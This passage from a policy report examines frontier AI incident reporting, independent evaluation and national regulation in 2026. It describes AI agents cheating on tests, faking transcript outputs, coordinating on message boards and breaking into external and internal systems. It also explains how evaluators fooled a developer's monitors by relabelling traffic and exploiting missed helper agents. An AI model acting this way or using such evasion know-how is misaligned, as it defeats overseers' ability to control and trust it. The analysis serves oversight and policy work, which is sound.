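Companies have also disclosed incidents that they had no legal duty to report. In September, OpenAI revealed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and KQED warned that silence from Google DeepMind and Meta did not mean they had had no incidents. Both companies disclosed incidents by the end of September. The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on which companies choose to look for incidents and disclose them.

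The most detailed work on how to carry out SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify what the companies say.

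Ziosi and colleagues find that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, and they expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They think California's early choices will shape its approach for years, particularly how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. They also conclude that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The July incident, the best known of the law's first year, supports that last point because it produced no mandatory report. Their report is a guide to implementation, so it does not settle Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance. Some contributors have since moved to Cal OES, Anthropic or OpenAI, which reflects their expertise but also gives them an interest in how the law develops.

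### Employees who report dangers

If a company decides that an incident is not reportable, the state may learn of it only from an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. The definition would cover a safety researcher at OpenAI and perhaps the staff on call on June 27. It probably would not cover an engineer on another team who came across the agents' message board. That engineer would be protected only by general employment law, which is poorly suited to cases where someone reports a danger but no rule has been broken.

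New York's protection is weaker. The final RAISE Act leaves out the whistleblower provisions of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission is especially unfortunate because the law's reporting deadline depends on when the company "determines" that an incident has occurred, and an employee may be the only person who can show that managers knew earlier. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. To be protected, an employee who sees something dangerous must therefore also have reason to think it is illegal, which is difficult when the Act's application to internal models is in dispute.

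Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. But employees risk less by giving an opinion about the industry than by disclosing details of an unreleased model, which are usually confidential. The people who discussed OpenAI's security with Mission Local and KQED included an unnamed former employee and Ariel Herbert-Voss, the company's first security hire, who now runs another firm. At OpenAI, Herbert-Voss had worked on what would happen when models could cheat their way through the company's infrastructure. The state would have benefited from hearing that concern from a current employee before July.

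### Secrecy and the company's own account

Companies have two main reasons to keep reports confidential, one of which is commercial. When xAI sued California over a different law, on training data, it called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that such data is valuable because it is not public (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Rivals could similarly learn from a detailed risk report how much a company's models speed up the company's own research.

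The other reason is security, since a list of who can copy the weights and which actions trigger an alarm would help a thief. Delaney and colleagues therefore want insider threats covered in a separate confidential annex, and point out that companies rarely publish the results of attacks on their own security. They add that a misbehaving model might read a published report and learn how its monitors work.

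These are good reasons to withhold some details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep them confidential. SB 53 also keeps secret some information that these reasons don't cover. For example, the share of planted attacks that a monitor caught reveals little about how the monitor works, and the date a company sent its quarterly summary reveals nothing sensitive.

These reports give regulators only the company's account. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but the events of 2026 largely support its objection. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*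 (2026) similarly calls the law foundational but limited and questions whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. This deters lies, but it can also encourage vague reports. A company that says its monitors catch 82% of planted attacks risks being proved wrong, while calling the monitoring "advanced" gives a court almost nothing to test. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since the Midas Project could object only because OpenAI had made a specific promise.

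A required format would remove much of this incentive, because every developer would have to report the same types of figures. Cal OES could compare a company's reports with its earlier ones and with other companies' reports, and ask about numbers that looked implausible. It still could not tell whether the 200 planted attacks were realistic or whether the company had left out its worst week. To check either, someone outside the company would have to see the logs and run tests on the model.

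## Access for outside reviewers

What a company lets outside reviewers see determines whether they can check its risk report. Suppose the company claims that its monitors cover its internal agents and catch most of their misbehaviour. Anyone who reads the published report can judge whether the argument makes sense, but only a reviewer with access inside the company can send disguised traffic through the live monitors and see what gets past them.

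### What each level of access can check

Published reports are the easiest evidence to get, but they are also the easiest to misread. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic escaped monitoring (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Yet the software that reads models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The figure may have been accurate for the traffic OpenAI counted, but readers could not tell what it left out.

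A careful reader can still catch bad reasoning. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and questions. Much of the other evidence was not public. METR had seen some of it through earlier work with the company, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

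Most outside testing so far has used a model through an API, a connection that lets a tester's software send it requests. This is enough to test whether the model has a certain skill and whether its filters stop misuse, but it does not show which permissions the model has inside the company. Testing only the finished model can also miss what happened in training. While OpenAI's o3 was learning new abilities, the share of cases in which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Charnock and colleagues warn that a troubling tendency can appear partway through training and then become hidden because the model has learned to word its reasoning innocently.

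Reviewers can measure the model's full ability if they have a version without safeguards. They may also need such a version to do their work. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack, filters on GPT-5.6 Sol obstructed its analysis until OpenAI switched them off. But testing a version without safeguards could show that a model is good at breaking out of sandboxes without showing whether the company's own sandboxes would contain it.

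Reviewers can use internal records to compare the list of agent runs with the list of monitored runs, or to check a reported catch rate against the test that produced it. However, the company usually selects the records, and the agents may have altered them. METR found faked commands or outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed at OpenAI.

A reviewer working on site can test a developer's systems directly. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. Changing a single setting made an agent's traffic look as if it came from a different program, so the monitors ignored it. A bug also made them miss helper agents launched by other agents. Simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors, even after a warning about the attack. METR thought the problem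 with the setting would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure.

| Access | Can check | Cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence | Whether the evidence is accurate or complete |
| The finished model | Its skills, refusals and public filters | How staff use and monitor it |
| A version without safeguards | What it can do at full strength | Whether the company could contain it |
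| Internal records | Whether reported figures match the logs | Events that the logs omit or misstate |
| Presence on site | How monitors and sandboxes work in practice | Anything outside the agreed scope |

### Embedded assessment

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in a developer's offices, with roughly the same access to its systems, staff and documents as an employee. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues, who work at GovAI, Harvard, Stanford and the think tank Pour Demain, recommended that developers start hosting these assessments immediately. They want evaluators to cover at least monitoring, security controls and alignment.

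To assess monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors covered a given activity, whether a monitor flagged it, and whether a suitable reviewer saw the flag in time. The last step is easy to neglect, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated human review of what its monitors flag.

Evaluators could test security controls by telling a capable model to escape from a sandbox the company actually uses, then timing how long the escape goes unnoticed. As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has tried an embedded assessment of this kind. It would have been the most useful embedded assessment for OpenAI to host in June.

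Alignment work would take the most expertise. Evaluators would test checkpoints during training, sample the model's training exercises, and ask researchers whether their methods will still work in three, six and twelve months. Charnock and colleagues cite a deliberately bad test case from Anthropic, a model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus" that strongly tended to seek rewards. The company's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment, so an outsider who saw only the scores would have been reassured, yet the model readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

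Few organisations can do this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) named METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was also in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, whose staff have an unusually good reason to be strict with an AI developer.

To protect the company's secrets, the evaluators would work on company laptops that log their activity, see only what their subject requires, and take no copies away. They might also have to wait before joining a competitor. American law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. These precautions are reasonable, but the company should not control the evaluators' notes too closely, because it would then learn what they suspected before they had finished looking.

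To stay independent, evaluators would disclose their conflicts of interest, keep control of the text of their reports, and take no payment that depends on the result. The developer would promise not to sue them for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues also want the assessment to be continuous, since a monitoring system can change within weeks of a review. One precedent is the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Inspectors who stay for years may grow too friendly with the staff, so colleagues from outside the site should review their findings.

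Developers' worries are partly legal. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's findings. As long as assessments are voluntary, only companies that agree to them take this risk. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers will largely have to accept it, because assessments are partly meant to find improper conduct. That is right in principle, but it will not persuade a reluctant company, which is a good argument for making assessments compulsory.

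### Six days at OpenAI

Three people investigated the July attack: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from July 29 to 31. OpenAI invited them back for August 5 and 6 and August 15 and 16, for a total of six days.

Redwood's summary of METR's report gives the period the investigators studied as July 7 to 13 and attributes those dates to OpenAI. According to the full report, OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the investigators' data came from July 7 or later. They had permission to study 18 days and mostly studied seven. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model had first gained administrator access to the package service that day. The investigators had no mandate to check this claim.

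The agreed scope was seven questions about the agents, such as what they did, why, and whether they hid it. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the bad behaviour. The answer was partly yes, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the test authors themselves estimated that 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way.

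The review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, its planned repairs, the message boards that agents had used since May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators therefore could not assess OpenAI's failures of supervision. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so their work does not confirm the company's account.

Within the scope of the review, the outside reviewers had substantial access. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The reviewers also learned that the agents had been told to use one specified flaw in each target and that any other approach would count as a failure. OpenAI's report leaves out these instructions.

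The extra visits were short but important. At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected that the set was incomplete, and the company supplied a much larger one for the third visit. To test the new set, they picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that it covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Until that visit, they had thought the recurring word "PHASEONE" meant a stage in a project, a mistake that a report written after two days would presumably have included. It was actually the name of an agent that organised much of the cheating.

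The investigators could not query the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was prudent, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would have gone further in other circumstances. The AI agents that helped with the analysis were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

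OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The noted cuts include details of how the main model was trained. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR admitted that, while editing, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It stood by its findings, and its openness about this pressure makes them easier to trust.

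### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its next large assessment, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 138 person-days, compared with at most 18 on site at OpenAI. The team held about 15 interviews and saw performance data on unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

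METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduced the finding as development moving "around twice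 as quickly" as a year earlier, a simpler claim than METR's.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because a description of how AI speeds up research could help other developers do the same. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it showed.

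The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version of the same risk report was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

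In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was not false, but it presented a close call as a clear negative, and readers of the public report could not have known this.

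### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test frontier models. Both were originally called AI Safety Institutes, and neither is a regulator. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies before release.

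Government testers have some advantages over a non-profit, since they can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks and do not need a developer's goodwill to stay in business. They still need that goodwill to get access to a model, because the agreements are voluntary. Britain found this when companies were slow to provide the early access they had promised. Early access also covers only the model, so an institute can learn that a system is dangerous without learning how many of the developer's staff already use it, or under what controls.

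In September 2026 the United States asked to test new models before the British institute sees them. If each country needed four weeks, testing one after the other would take eight weeks instead of four. A company in a hurry would probably shorten the second test, which would weaken it as an independent check on the first. On the other hand, most of the leading developers are American, and their own government has the best claim to know first if one of their models threatens national security.

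Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, does not settle which government tests first. American developers have kept their ties with the British government, and several agreed to a new set of British safety principles in early December. Anthropic has given METR, a private organisation, the closest access it has announced for any outside reviewer.

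### An internal audit department

A company's own staff could also do some of this checking. An internal audit department examines whether the rest of the company follows its rules, and normally reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Banks and other large companies have long had such departments.

Internal auditors avoid most of the problems that make outside access difficult. They are already bound to secrecy, they know the systems, and nobody has to negotiate their scope for each visit. An audit team at OpenAI that could see every group's alerts and had to report unexplained ones to the board would have had a fair chance of connecting the warning signs before the July attack.

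But such a department can only partly replace an outside reviewer. The company hires the auditors, sets their pay and can give them other work. They usually cannot publish, so the public would learn only the findings the company chose to pass on. They may also share the company's mistaken assumptions, such as a belief that a sandbox is secure because it always has been. A good audit department could make outside reviews cheaper by testing the monitors every week. The outsiders could then repeat a sample of its tests and look into any that came out differently.

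### Who controls the review

Developers choose their own reviewers, and so far they have mostly chosen METR, which led all three embedded assessments described here. METR is well qualified, but a field with one main reviewer depends heavily on that reviewer's judgement and its good relations with developers. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say over reviewers, which takes some of the choice away from managers. It would be better for an outside body to keep a list of qualified teams and assign them in turn, although there may not be enough teams for that yet.

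METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the July transcripts, and Anthropic also supplied free tokens. The financial conflict of interest is smaller than the sum suggests, because free model use does not pay anyone's salary. METR could not have done the work at OpenAI in the time available without it. However, relying on free use lets a company decide how deeply a reviewer can investigate. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit tenfold over the three visits, but a less helpful company could have left it unchanged.

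Accenture's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but the two announced a major business partnership in December 2025. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to avoid significant commercial ties with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a doubtful choice for any review whose findings could hurt sales of Anthropic's models.

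Developers decide whom to admit and when, so they can invite reviewers when they expect favorable findings. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors already make, would help. For now, developers can refuse such visits, though a legislature could give someone the right to enter.

The sharpest dispute is over publication. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every three months, which the company could redact only on narrow grounds. They cite Amodei's proposal that a developer may remove commercially sensitive information, among other categories, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. A company can follow this rule and still leave the public with little more than a conclusion. The evidence that Anthropic removed in November was commercially sensitive by any ordinary definition, but it was also most of what a reader would have needed to judge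 the conclusion.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that a review had taken place. They concede that this would keep adverse findings from the public, but think it might persuade more companies to take part. The clause would be a mistake, because companies would use it mainly for the reviews the public most needed to read. If some evidence is too sensitive to publish, a second team could read the unredacted report on the company's premises and publish only whether it agreed with the first team.

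## How national and international approaches compare

Suppose a company trains a frontier model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing it, the company uses it for six weeks to help build the next model, having it write training code and launch experiments. The company earns $10 billion a year, has spent more than $10 billion on AI in the past three years, and already sells an older model. All of this happens in whichever jurisdiction is under discussion, so the company is never exempt from a law merely because it is foreign.

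This case is easier for regulators than one in which a company never releases its model, because the release eventually brings the model to their attention. But most regulators would learn about the six weeks too late to act.

### The EU and the American states

In the EU, the model's later sale settles much of the argument about whether the AI Act covers it, which lawyers could dispute if it were never sold. The Commission's position is that the provider's duties began with pre-training. The company must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The AI Office should therefore know that the model exists before the six weeks begin, though it may know little else. A company that has signed the code of practice runs lighter tests at trigger points it chose, and must complete its full assessment before the sale.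 The maximum fine would be 3% of turnover, or $300 million.

California's SB 53 directly covers extensive internal use, but its reporting timetable is slow for this project. If the six weeks run from January 10 to February 21 and the company sends its quarterly summary on March 31, Cal OES learns about the model more than a month after its release. The office cannot order the company to stop. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which this company earns in about 53 minutes. New York's RAISE Act will work in nearly the same way from January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

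### Congress's competing bills

No federal statute covers the six weeks. Companies can submit to government testing under voluntary agreements, and in early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Several members of Congress have proposed stricter rules. Their bills differ mainly in what the government could stop and which powers the states would lose.

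Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework covering risks from internal use. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day. States could not regulate the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how people use them.

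The draft's override of state law drew most of the criticism. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but said it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. The draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026), which made it harder to pass as a single bill.

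On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The House referred it to two committees, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that it narrows the override of state law to three subjects. States could not add new duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing or incident reporting.

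Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the imaginary company's public framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it. Every year, a third party with no financial interest in the company would check that the company follows the framework. Because of its size, the company would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private reviewer that the Commerce Department licenses. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the reviewer could see unredacted records at any time, so it could examine the new model in week two instead of reading about it in spring.

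Under the FRONTIER Act, if the reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. The Act is better on two points than the AI Kill Switch Act, which has no such expiry dates and lets the government act only after an incident outside structured testing.

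The bill sets a high bar for action, though, because it defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face probably fell below those thresholds. It might still have been reportable, because the bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt. The July text does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it had regained control in time.

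A company that broke its framework throughout the six weeks would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or $42 million in total, for that one violation. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

The bill has three other weaknesses in how it covers unreleased models. It uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach, and it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the law would cover a shrinking share of the strongest models unless Congress amended it. The bill also defines a "substantial modification" as a change in how a company deploys a model. Giving an internal model control of training runs could be the riskiest decision in a project, but it might not meet that definition.

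The third weakness is that reviewers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For an internal model, the main benefit is faster research, which goes mostly to the company, while other people bear much of the risk. A reviewer could count both honestly and still approve a risk that the public would reject. Reviewers have some reason to be strict, since they can lose their licence for failing to report inadequate safeguards in a model they verified. But the company chooses its reviewer, and few organisations could do the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government should do the reviews first, because an independent private market does not exist yet.

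In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The addition would help, since the July bill's list of framework topics includes securing model weights but not sandboxes. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). An outline is further from becoming law than a bill, and even H.R. 9925 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

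Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different plan, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had published no text by September 14 and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, outlined six principles of her own (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*).

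A power to block a release would have no effect during the six weeks, because the company isn't releasing anything then. The duty of care might do more if a court accepted that designing a product safely includes controlling the models that help build it, but a court would decide that in a lawsuit years later.

### Ten gaps in British law

Britain has no statute on frontier AI, although its government testers are among the best. The UK government has told Parliament that it prefers to regulate most AI at the point of use, through the existing regulators of fields such as medicine and banking. This approach suits a tool that reads X-rays, but a model that writes its developer's training code has no obvious point of use outside the developer, so no particular regulator is responsible for it.

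UK minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs on July 8 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but noted that the AI Security Institute already tests recent leading models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. After OpenAI's disclosure two weeks later, the government was asked in a letter on the UK Parliament website whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

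The House of Commons committee that covers business and science opened a long-term inquiry in October, with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), appeared on November 18 and lists ten gaps.

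Three of the gaps on the committee's list would affect what happens to the imaginary project. One is the lack of sufficient controls on internal use, training and containment before release. In Britain, the company could run the whole six-week project without any frontier AI law requiring it to test the model first, keep it in a secure environment or tell an official that it existed. This is the most serious gap on the list for the research and development stage, because a rule that starts at release would not close it.

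Another is the lack of a legal right of access to models. The committee does not deny that voluntary cooperation has worked well, but objects that it guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the AI Security Institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. A right of access would help with the six weeks only if it began before internal use and covered the company's sandboxes and monitoring. A right to test the finished model shortly before launch would do little more than write the present practice into law.

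The third is the lack of powers "to restrict or halt deployment", as the committee's summary puts it. If Parliament copied that wording and "deployment" meant only release, the powers would not cover internal use, the same flaw that Kwon and Casper found in an earlier American bill. The committee also writes of "internal deployment", so it may well intend the wider meaning, but a statute would have to say so explicitly.

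The remaining seven gaps concern the rules around these powers. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, so an official with the power to stop a model would have no agreed standard for when to use it. Britain does not require independent checks of developers' safety claims, or evidence of safety before release, or reports of serious incidents. It also lacks stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be undone. The committee is particularly worried about open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies of the weights after publishing them. People harmed by AI lack adequate ways to obtain redress, and whistleblowers have too little protection.

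The committee wants the government to combine targeted laws with a statutory duty to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles the Senate's duty of care and would have the same difficulty with harm that passes through a later model. The committee cannot make the government do any of this, but by custom ministers reply within about two months. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already listed design and development among the points where existing British protections have problems.

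### Japan and South Korea

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, explicitly covers research and development, and its full title includes the phrase. Unlike Japan's 2017 guidelines, it does not exempt closed laboratories. It also applies to companies that use AI in their own business activities, so it covers internal use whether or not the company sells or supplies the system to others.

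The law places few obligations on the company once it applies. Businesses are to cooperate with government measures, and developers are to follow general principles, including transparency in how they develop and use AI. If improper development or use infringes people's rights, the government can study the case and give guidance and advice. It cannot fine a developer under the act or order it to halt an experiment. An official who discovered the project in week three could write to the company, which would probably reply, since ignoring the government in Japan has consequences beyond those set out in statute. This is a weak safeguard when a company is under pressure from foreign rivals.

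South Korea's AI Basic Act, which came into force on January 22, 2026, is the more demanding law. It is partly industrial policy, but it also requires developers of the systems trained with the most computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. These developers must set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

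The phrase "throughout the system's life" should include six weeks of internal use, but it is less clear who owes the duty. The act applies to AI businesses, and it defines a developer as someone who both develops and provides AI. The imaginary company already sells an older model, so it is an AI business before it releases the new one. A start-up with no product could argue that it was not an AI business until launch day, however strong its internal model.

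The ministry can investigate a suspected breach and order the company to stop or correct it, which is more than California can do. But the company can be fined only for ignoring the order, not for neglecting the risk assessment, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect. For a company of this size, the order would matter only because of the public embarrassment or the trouble that defying a regulator can cause elsewhere.

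### China's framework and standards

In China, the imaginary project would probably need an ethics committee's approval before training began, at least if the company judged it risky enough to apply for review. The committee could suspend the work later, but the six weeks could easily fall between two of its follow-up reviews.

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, do not apply to companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Security assessments and registration with the authorities therefore come when a company prepares its public service, after the internal work is done. The EU has a similar exemption for work before a product reaches the market, and both leave safety during internal development uncovered.

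National standards also cover a slightly earlier stage of development, the selection of training data. Under a standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025, developers sample each source of training material and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. The rule is precise enough for an inspector to check, but it mostly protects the public from harmful chatbot output and would not reveal whether a model was sabotaging the code for its successor.

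The AI Safety Governance Framework addresses that danger more directly. The first version, which China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published in September 2024, advised developers to secure their training environments. The second version followed a year later and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is not binding and sets no threshold at which a company must stop. However, parts of it can become standards, which regulators can later make compulsory, so it may shape what Chinese developers have to do in a few years. For now, a Chinese company faces its strictest check before a project starts and another before the public launch, with little required in between.

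### The research clause in Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council is separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the treaty. Article 3 excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

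The treaty's exception is well drafted for experiments that go wrong because it depends on what a test could do to people. The EU AI Act's rule depends on whether a test happens in real-world conditions, which a planned sandbox test does not, and Japan's old guidelines depended on whether the laboratory was secure. A hacking test with its safeguards switched off could expose private data if it escaped, so it plausibly falls within the treaty from the start, even if nothing leaks. However, someone has to recognise the potential for harm in advance, and OpenAI did not expect its agents to reach Hugging Face.

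Whether the research clause covers the six weeks depends on what "made available for use" means. The company's engineers use the model every day, so in ordinary language it has been available since the first morning, and the clause no longer covers it. A government that wanted the treaty to apply narrowly could reply that the phrase means available to outsiders. The text does not settle this, and there is a similar dispute over "own use" in the EU.

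Two of the treaty's provisions apply even to research it otherwise excludes. They call on states to enable supervised environments for experiments and to exchange information about AI's effects on rights, including risks that appear in research. This exchange could be useful after an incident, because one government could warn another before a product reaches the market.

The treaty binds the states that ratify it, and companies only through those states. Its full rules apply to public bodies and to private actors working for them. A state must also address risks from other private actors, but it can choose how. A state could therefore ratify the treaty, keep relying on voluntary promises from frontier developers, and argue that it had complied. States do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, an exemption that might matter for a model with strong hacking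 abilities.

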